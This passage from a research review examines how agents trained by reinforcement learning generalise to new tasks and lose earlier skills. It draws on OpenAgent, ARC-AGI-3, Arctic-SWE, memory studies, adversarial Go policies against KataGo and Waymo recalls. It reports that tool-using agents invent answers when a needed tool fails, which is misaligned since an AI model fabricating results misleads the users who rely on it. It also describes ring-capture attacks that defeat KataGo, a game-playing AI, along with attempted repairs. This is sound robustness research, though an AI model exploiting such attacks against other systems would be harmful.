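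Step-by-step reasoning made a larger difference in some cases. Liu and colleagues trained agents in ALFWorld that wrote out their reasoning before each action, and others that gave only the action. When they started from a model already trained in WebShop, the agent without reasoning succeeded slightly more often than the agent with reasoning in ALFWorld (77.0% against 73.0%) but far less often in WebShop (0.8% against 15.2%). Testing only in ALFWorld would therefore have favoured the agent that had lost nearly all its ability to complete WebShop tasks.

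### Changing the request, the tools or the feedback

Moving to a new environment changes many things at once, so Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed them separately in a setting they call OpenAgent. Their agents answered questions about places in Beijing using 12 software tools, such as one that finds a place's name from its phone number. The names and numbers were random strings, so facts from pretraining could not help. They trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and another to imitate correct solutions.

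The table shows accuracy in percent at the end of training. Where Lv and colleagues altered three tools in turn, the figure is an average.

| Change | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Irrelevant text surrounds the request | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Random codes replace tool names | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| A familiar tool name has a new function | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
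| A tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| A tool's reply points to a replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| The domain changes from places to medical services | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| The tools depend on one another in reverse order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning usually coped better than the imitator. When a tool returned a message saying that another tool had replaced it, the first agent switched to the replacement, while the imitator often carried on as if the call had worked. Lv and colleagues suggest that the imitator never learned to check replies because every call in its demonstrations succeeded, whereas the agent trained by reinforcement learning had made failed calls during training.

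Irrelevant text in the request reversed the ranking. The agent trained by imitation lost 7 points, and the agent trained with reinforcement learning lost 30. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the kind of shift. In Wibowo and colleagues' gridworld, the ranking of learning methods also depended on the kind of shift.

The two bottom rows show that the agent trained by reinforcement learning handled a new subject much better than a new order of steps. In the medical version, every tool had an exact counterpart in the original set, so the same sequence of steps still worked under new names, and the agent kept 96% of its accuracy. In the reversed version, the subject stayed the same but the old sequence no longer worked. For example, the agent had learned to look up a name from a phone number, but the tool now needed the name to find the number. The agent kept only 48%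 of its accuracy, although the instructions explained the new order.

Both trained agents also seldom refused impossible requests, in which a necessary tool failed and no substitute existed. The imitator ignored the error and invented an answer. The agent trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but still invented an answer. Every training question had an answer, and 80% of the reward in reinforcement learning depended on giving the right one, so the agent had no reason to learn to refuse. The untrained model refused 12.2% of impossible requests, and the imitator refused 0.2%. Adding failed calls and refusals to the demonstrations raised the imitator's refusal rate to 99.6%. Lv and colleagues did not try a similar remedy with reinforcement learning.

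### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Unlike the environments described so far, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes with no description of the task. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell, and must work out from the results what the controls do and how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblances to existing games. They kept 110 of the games private, and included a game only if at least two people with no special training had finished it.

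The score measures how efficiently a player learns. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a, the level's score is

S = (h / a)²

up to a limit slightly above the human level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, so a system that finishes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%.

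At launch, the best model on the semi-private games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. These scores are now out of date.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It identifies three common failures:

- The model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how that helped. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. It never combined them to reproduce the target picture.
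- The model mistook the game for one it knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout and wasted its actions on tests that made sense only there.
- The model won a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 finished one opening level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to match shapes and push them, and it never recovered from the mistake.

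The confusion with Breakout shows a drawback of broad pretraining. A model that has seen more games has more ways to mistake a new game for an old one. An agent with a learned task code can make a similar mistake by assigning the countryside the code for a quiet suburb.

Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in its best run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Astra recorded each game in its notes as a compact set of rules, positions and planned moves, which the earlier models had failed to build.

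By November 20, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The best models had solved the benchmark, but several smaller or cheaper recent models scored far lower, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

### How much the harness contributes

A language model plays through a harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and determines what carries over from earlier turns. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries over only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

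| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what the agent can remember. It resembles the difference between an RL² agent that carries its hidden state across episodes and one that must start each episode from a short summary.

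TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the new harness with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so the new model added about 55 points and the new harness added about 37 more.

A harness can also be too specialized. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the other public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with one of these harnesses and 0% without it. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The human designers had, in effect, built in a strategy that worked only in some games.

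None of these tests isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are finished products that may also differ in size, pretraining data and much else. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were to the later models. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* warned that a developer could generate large numbers of similar games and train on them. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. If it happened here too, the private games would be new in their details but familiar in kind, like an unseen Procgen level.

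### Broader skill or narrower skill?

The best evidence that reinforcement learning broadens skill comes from tests where the rules stay the same and the tasks get harder. Xi and colleagues split WebShop's tasks into easy and hard and trained the 7-billion-weight model only on the easy ones. Its score on the hard tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached after training on the hard tasks themselves. In OpenAgent, the agent trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate than the untrained model after every change in the table, even with the tools in reverse order. Skills such as writing a good search query or reading an error message can help on tasks well beyond those used in training.

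The other view is that each round of training fits the model more closely to one environment and makes it worse at the others. When Liu and colleagues extended SciWorld training from 150 to 240 steps, success in SciWorld rose from 38.2% to 59.8% but fell in all three other environments. Doubling the training in Sokoban lowered success in ALFWorld and SciWorld but raised it in WebShop from 34.0% to 36.9%.

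The two views are compatible if the outcome depends on which habits the training rewards. Careful searching helps in both SearchQA and WebShop, but choosing from a list helps only in environments that provide one. The reward in BabyAI did not depend on being able to act without a list, so the model could lose that ability during training without earning less reward.

These controlled studies used models with 3 to 8 billion weights and mostly tested transfer after training in a single environment. They are good evidence that narrow reinforcement learning can do harm, but weaker evidence about large models, whose developers may train them in many environments. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that large models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where training can check their answers exactly. Astra's performance five months later counts against the strongest form of that claim,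 unless its training included many similar games.

To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, a tester would have to compare the finished Astra with a copy from just before that stage of training, running both in the same harness on games neither had practised. If the earlier copy scored 60% and the finished model 95%, reinforcement learning would have broadened the model's skill. If both scored 95%, the ability would have come from something other than reinforcement learning.

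## Language-model agents that lose earlier skills

A language-model agent can lose skills it has mastered, even as it keeps training on tasks of the same kind. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by retesting their agents on coding tasks the agents had mastered and then stopped practising.

### Coding tasks that left the training pool

The agents were two versions of the language model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights (4B and 9B). Each task was to fix a bug in a real software project. The agent could run commands and edit code for up to 100 turns, and it earned a reward of 1 if the edited code passed the project's tests and 0 otherwise. The 7,500 tasks came from three collections: R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE.

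At each training step, the agent made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. As with GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts succeed. Liu and colleagues permanently retired a task from the pool the first time this happened. By step 350, they had retired 44% of the 4B agent's tasks.

The 4B agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of coding problems, peaked at 64.2% at step 250 and fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 steps. To find out whether the agent had also become worse at its retired tasks, the researchers took 300 from each collection. They tested the agent four times on each task with its weights from step 350, and again with those from step 500. They did the same for the 9B agent. The table shows average rewards.

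| Collection | 4B, step 350 | 4B, step 500 | 9B, step 350 | 9B, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

The 4B agent lost 0.10 to 0.12 on every collection. The 9B agent lost at most 0.013, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

The 4B agent's loss is regression in the strict sense, because the tasks and the grading stayed the same and only the weights changed. WebShop scores dropped after training in a different environment, BabyAI, but the 4B agent was still training on tasks from the same three collections, limited to those it hadn't yet mastered. A navigation agent would be in the same position if its developer removed the city addresses it always reached and let it practise only the difficult ones.

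In a simple model from the same paper, an agent learns unsolved tasks at rate g and loses solved ones at rate d, so the share of tasks it has mastered cannot stay above g/(g + d). With g = 0.09 and d = 0.01, for example, the limit is 90%. Retiring a task removes the direct practice that would restore it after a loss, so only practice on similar tasks can protect it.

Agents can also lose skills they are still practising. Liu and colleagues trained the 4B model repeatedly on 160 tasks. With one publicly available training setup, its success rate rose to about 70%, then collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. One problem was that the surrounding software repaired the agent's malformed commands, so attempts containing them could still earn a reward. After the researchers fixed this and several other faults, the agent's success rate averaged about 96% in passes 200 to 230. Sanati and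 colleagues also note that neural networks can forget even when the mix of tasks doesn't change.

### Luck, hidden losses and badly formed output

Some tasks might have left the pool by luck. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 17% chance of solving it eight times in a row, and at 90% the chance is 43%. If most retirements had been lucky, the retired tasks would have scored around 0.8 or 0.9 at step 350. They scored about 0.95, so the agent had mastered most of them. Luck also can't explain the later fall, because it would have lowered both sets of scores.

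The training score gave little warning of the loss. The average reward on the remaining tasks was bound to fall as easy tasks left the pool, so Liu and colleagues adjusted it by crediting every retired task with a reward of 1:

adjusted score = [m + (D − m) r] / D

Here D is the original number of tasks, m is the number retired, and r is the average reward on the rest. At step 250, the adjusted score was 0.636. At step 450, the agent had retired 48% of the tasks and averaged 0.258 on the others, so the adjusted score was 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.258 = 0.614. Most of that score came from counting each retired task as 1, an assumption that could not be checked against the training data. If the retired tasks had counted for 0.85 each, roughly what they scored at step 500, the adjusted score would have been 0.54.

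Malformed output accounts for part of the loss. An attempt that ends in a malformed command or a cut-off response earns −1, and the number of such attempts on the R2E-Gym tasks rose from 3 in 1,200 to 28. Even if all 25 extra attempts would otherwise have succeeded, they account for only about 0.04 of the 0.10 drop. The rest came from well-formed attempts that failed to fix the bug. Liu and colleagues suggest that replaying retired tasks could restore lost knowledge and that stricter training on format could address the malformed output.

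### Why did the larger model keep its skills?

The retested 9B agent had the same task pool, grading and settings as the 4B agent, so the starting model was the only deliberate difference. The retest did not use the later 9B agent that produced the paper's main result of 65.7% on SWE-bench Verified. That agent had a larger task pool, more up-to-date training attempts and a different limit on how much each attempt could count.

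Each agent was tested on tasks from its own retired set, but the two sets overlapped heavily. The 9B agent had retired almost as many tasks as the 4B agent, reaching 41% by step 350. On the 300 R2E-Gym tasks chosen from the 4B agent's retired set, the 9B agent scored 0.960 at step 500 and the 4B agent scored 0.851. Differences in the test tasks are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the 4B model lacked the capacity to keep its old skills while learning harder tasks, but they did not test this. A small model can also forget skills it has room for. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a model with only 2 million weights on four simple tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. Ordinary training destroyed the model's accuracy on earlier tasks, but it retained that accuracy when later training included examples generated by a copy of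 itself saved before each new task. Fixing software is much harder than sorting digits, so capacity may still matter for the 4B agent.

The timing of the tests may also have favored the 9B agent. The 4B agent's SWE-bench score peaked at step 250, before both retests, while the retested 9B agent's score peaked at step 600, after both. The 9B agent might have begun to forget after the retests. Liu and colleagues also retested only one training run of each model, so chance could explain part of the difference.

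### RL's Razor: comparing reinforcement learning with imitation

Developers can also teach a language model a new task by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on math questions, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model, OpenVLA, to pick up a can. They then tested older skills, such as the language model's common sense and programming and the robot model's ability to open and close drawers.

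Training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning each achieved. With reinforcement learning, performance on older skills stayed nearly constant as performance on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task only by losing older skills, and the difference was largest in math.

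The measure that Shenfeld and colleagues linked to forgetting, KL divergence on the new task, is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(a | x) ln [π₀(a | x) / π(a | x)]

where π₀ is the original policy and π is the trained one. The sum runs over the possible outputs a, and the result is averaged over inputs x from the new task.

Suppose two roads from a country junction lead to the same farm. The original policy turns left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. An expert's recorded trips mostly turn right, and after imitating them the policy turns right 90% of the time. The divergence is

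0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

In reinforcement learning, both turns earn the same reward, so training favors neither and the divergence stays near 0. Both agents reach the farm every time, but only the imitator has changed its behavior. If the left turn were a dead end, reinforcement learning would have to change the policy too, and turning right 90% of the time would again give a divergence of 1.76.

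Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the successful policy closest to the original. Here they measure closeness by the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the trained policy to the original.

To test the prediction more thoroughly, the researchers took a small network that had learned to classify images of digits as odd or even and to recognize clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. For language models, the curve explained 71%.

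Shenfeld and colleagues then labeled the digits with example answers that were all correct and as close as possible to the original network's behavior. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage in this test therefore seems to come from staying close to the original policy, which other methods can also do.

### Replications and counterexamples

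Other studies have also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the link with KL divergence is less consistent. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting, and removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to training the model on answers it generates as it learns.

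Across the models and tasks tested, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. In one small Llama model, reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 70.6 and no loss of other skills. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions produced a smaller divergence, 61.1, but lowered performance on other tasks by 26.2 points. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each correlation was based on only six data points.

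*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) provides the clearest counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning prevents forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter image-and-text model on five tasks, one after another: medical questions, navigation (giving a sequence of directions), math, puzzles and financial charts.

The table shows accuracy in percent. Backward transfer, in percentage points, follows from the two averages before it.

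| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average at the end | Backward transfer | Navigation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 | 5.7 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 | 15.3 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −8.2 | 32.7 |
| GSPO, a related algorithm | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 | 43.2 |
| CPO, the paper's own method | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 | 73.7 |

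GRPO without the penalty forgot roughly half as much as supervised fine-tuning, but still scored below the model's original 20.8% on navigation. CPO adds a penalty for changing the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. This penalty is similar to elastic weight consolidation but simpler. The ordinary KL penalty helped in this comparison, but Luo and colleagues report that it did not consistently improve final accuracy across three model sizes.

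Luo and colleagues argue that the usual penalty fails because it measures divergence on the new task, which predicts forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar enough. For divergence measured on the old task, they prove that

loss on the old task ≤ B √(H · KL_old / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens (pieces of text) in an answer, and KL_old is the average divergence per token. With B = 1 and H = 1,000, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires an average divergence no greater than 0.00002. The bound is strict, and using it directly requires data from the old task.

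The choice of tasks may explain why forgetting was so much worse here than in *RL's Razor*. Luo and colleagues chose recent tasks that the model did poorly on at first, so it had only just acquired the skills it then lost. They argue that older benchmarks may overlap with pretraining data, which would make those skills easier to keep. But the model's broader abilities also declined, with average accuracy on a set of outside benchmarks falling from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO and to 44.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

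The distance between the new task and the starting policy may also matter. In a simulation with simple probability curves, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as the target moved further away. The junction with one dead end fits this result, because every successful policy there is far from the original.

### Losing skills through stored notes

An agent's stored notes can make it lose skills even when its weights stay fixed. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it solved every time without notes. The model then wrote general lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

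All the tasks were familiar, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage. In another test, the agent solved 43.2% of puzzles when it repeatedly rewrote its lessons and 76.6% when it kept the original worked examples instead.

Notes from one kind of task also caused failures on another. In the household simulator ALFWorld, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. The lessons had become too general and no longer specified when they applied. In WebShop, deleting one stored procedure raised the success rate, because that procedure kept the agent clicking "Next" when it should have bought the product.

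Coding agents can have the same problem. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined tasks that agents solved without memory but failed with memories from other domains. Some memories looked relevant but led to wrong assumptions, some gave agents false confidence in their checks, and others led them to apply a good practice where it wasn't appropriate. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that a rule for repairing errors helped on its own family of tasks but caused losses when the agent retrieved it for every task.

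Experience from another domain can also help. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) moved an agent's memory between two users whose tasks had little in common and found moderate gains in accuracy. *Use and Disuse* (2026) compared agents that kept their memory from an earlier domain to agents that started the new domain without any. Only two of the tested methods benefited from the old memory in both domain changes.

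These transfer studies mostly measure how old notes affect new tasks, not whether agents get worse at earlier ones. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both by giving GPT-5.6 Sol a long series of coding tasks, then retesting it on the first 50 and testing it on 50 others it had never practised. With each of two existing memory methods, the agent improved at first but eventually did worse on both sets than it did without memory.

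Their own method, Hippo, compares several attempts at a task before it writes a lesson, and it replaces old lessons that conflict with new ones. After 400 tasks, the agent with Hippo solved 86% of the first 50 tasks and 82% of the unseen ones. The better of the two existing methods reached 62% and 60%. Hippo kept 83 notes, while the other methods kept 270 and 665. All the tasks involved coding, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent's performance would suffer from notes on an entirely different kind of task.

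*LifeMem* (2026) measured backward transfer in five settings for agents with memory. One existing method retrieved irrelevant past attempts from a cluttered store, which lowered scores on earlier tasks. Grouping past attempts by the steps they involved gave positive backward transfer on average.

Backward transfer can miss a loss if a skill improves and then declines, so Dong and colleagues also compare the final score with the best score the agent has reached since it first encountered the task. If accuracy on an old task goes from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 0.7, backward transfer is +0.1, but the agent has also lost 0.1 from its best score.

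### Training on the test task itself

Test-time training updates a language model's weights on its current task, so it can cause forgetting unless the system restores the original weights afterwards, as MAML does.

The closest measurement comes from *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which updated a language model on six sets of facts in turn and tested it on all of them. After five further updates, the model retained 19.3% of its original recall of the first set. When half of the material in each later update came from earlier sets, it retained 84.8%. The test measured factual recall, so it doesn't directly measure an agent's ability to carry out tasks.

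Mixing in old material barely affected how well the model learned each new set. With or without it, the share of new facts the model learned fell from 54.8% for the first set to about 18% for the sixth.

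## Reports from agents in real use

A report from real use can show that an agent fails outside the laboratory, but usually not how often, because nobody publishes how many times the agent handled the same conditions without trouble. The report may not show the cause either. Companies seldom disclose what their agents trained on, so an outsider often can't tell whether the conditions were unfamiliar to the agent.

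Go programs are an exception. KataGo is a leading open-source program trained with reinforcement learning. Its developers publish its earlier versions, so anyone can reproduce and study its failures.

### Superhuman programs and rings of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play). Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

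In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

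Even amateurs can beat the adversary, but it defeats KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, while it surrounds the ring from outside and finally captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo was not being trained during these games, so its losses are new-task failure, not regression. The rules and reward were the same as in training, but the opponent was new, and in a two-player game the opponent's replies are part of the environment's dynamics. Self-play had rarely produced large rings of vulnerable stones, so the network had little training in judging them.

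Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, isolated the effect of the ring. They set up a small-board position that Black was winning, but a network they had trained gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they broke the ring by swapping one stone, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%. KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested that the program judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on larger groups. For example, a network that counts a group's empty neighboring points by passing totals from stone to stone could count the same points repeatedly when the stones form a ring.

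People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games, then played without a computer's help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server that had no connection to the researchers. Pelrine won more than 90% of the games, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

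An opponent searched for these positions, so the results prove that the weakness exists but not that it is common. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Its 97% loss rate against the adversary is very weak evidence of how often it would lose to an ordinary opponent.

### Attempts at repair

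In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

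Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this official repair and a repair of their own. In each of nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The table shows how often each version lost to an adversary trained against it.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
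| Original (2022) | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| Official repair, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| Official repair, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, but the new attacks still needed only 9% to 26% as much computation as the versions they defeated.

Each repair worked well against the attacks used in its training. One adversary used a different trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating positions then kept KataGo from recapturing. After the developers added examples to KataGo's training, this adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%. The same update cut the win rate of a ring-building adversary from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. But another adversary, which built larger rings, then won 75% of its games.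 All these rings pose the same problem to a human player, and an amateur could avoid losing to them almost every time.

The version trained in nine rounds also kept its defenses against earlier adversaries. Its training data still included games from every previous round, so it was in effect using replay, like the SAC agent in the parking experiments.

A third attempted repair changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A new adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause of the weakness. The researchers suspect that self-play is a cause, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits the mistake.

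Combining convolutional and transformer designs may help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested a mixed network on 24 games by the original adversary. The probability of a successful attack was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. The mixed network also played better in general, winning 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. However, both networks had learned 19-by-19 Go by imitating human games, not by reinforcement learning. A newly trained adversary would also be a harder test, since such adversaries defeated the earlier repairs.

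### What repair cost in ordinary play

Training against adversaries made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary games. At 4,096 visits, the original version beat the one trained in nine rounds 66% of the time. Tseng and colleagues put the gap at 107 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player with a lead of d points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is about 65% when d is 107. The repaired version was still far stronger than any human.

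This loss is regression, because KataGo had already mastered ordinary play. Its size probably depended on how much of the training data came from self-play. In preliminary tests, a share of 80% or less often made KataGo much weaker in ordinary games, while 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary. The researchers settled on about 90%. The adversarial games may not have caused the whole loss, because the researchers also switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play and trained it under only one set of rules.

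How much the official repair weakened the networks is harder to determine. The repaired networks also received more ordinary training and had a new design, so their overall strength doesn't show how strong they would have been without the repair.

### Failures that nobody had to search for

KataGo's official networks train on boards no larger than 19 by 19, but the program can run them on larger boards. An early forum post about this feature, in *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, reports that the networks seemed to work acceptably on boards up to 29 by 29. The networks begin to play nonsensically on boards more than 30 points wide, according to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's download page for specialized networks.

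One of these versions is a specialist for large boards, which a volunteer trained for months, starting from the official networks. The KataGo project estimates that it is many hundreds of Elo points stronger than the official networks on boards with widths in the high 20s, and that it wins virtually every game against them on boards with widths in the 30s. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of 91%. An official network can therefore play sensibly on a 28-by-28 board and still lose most of its games to the specialist. Whether that counts as a large failure on a new task depends on what the network's play is compared with.

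Go programs can also misplay rare openings. Tseng and colleagues arranged two games between their transformer program and the professional Ryan Li. The program misplayed a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger in the first game and lost. It won the second, in which Li agreed to avoid that opening. Two games are weak evidence, but the program had trained without positions from the Flying Dagger, and early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until its developers added such positions to its training.

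### Robotaxis on flooded roads and closed ramps

Robotaxis resemble the navigation agent more closely than Go programs do, but public reports give much less information about them. On April 20, 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas. The water swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on April 4.

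Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles for a software change, which it could make without taking the cars back. The car in the April 20 incident was on a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes the defect from the regulator's report: on faster roads, a car might detect standing water and slow down but fail to stop. The problem was therefore at least partly in how the software responded to water it had detected. The regulator estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, meaning that they all ran the affected software, not that every car would drive into every flood.

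In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The incidents took place in San Francisco and Phoenix. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) attributes them to software that could not recognize such zones and closures. Waymo said it had identified "an area of improvement" and was still operating normally on surface streets.

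Waymo's cars also had problems that did not involve floods or freeways. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) mentions that they stopped in traffic and caused gridlock during power outages in San Francisco in December 2025, and that there were complaints that they failed to yield to school buses in Austin. Drivers rarely face a citywide power outage, but school buses are a normal part of city traffic, so unfamiliarity is a less obvious explanation for the failure to yield.

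These reports don't cover whether Waymo trained its driving policy by reinforcement learning, imitation or a mixture of methods, or how many floods, closed ramps or power outages the training included. The incidents are therefore only analogies for how a reinforcement learning agent fails on new tasks. None of them involved a city-trained car on country roads, and the closest evidence on that change is still Mallak and Maalouf's simulated drives.

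We can't calculate a failure rate from these reports because they don't include how often Waymo's cars, which make more than half a million trips a week, met a flooded high-speed road. The two San Antonio incidents could be two failures in two encounters or two in a thousand. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites company data, covering 170 million miles, in which Waymo's cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. But flooded roads probably make up such a small share of those miles that the cars could fail on all of them without noticeably changing Waymo's overall safety record.

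### Regression after an update

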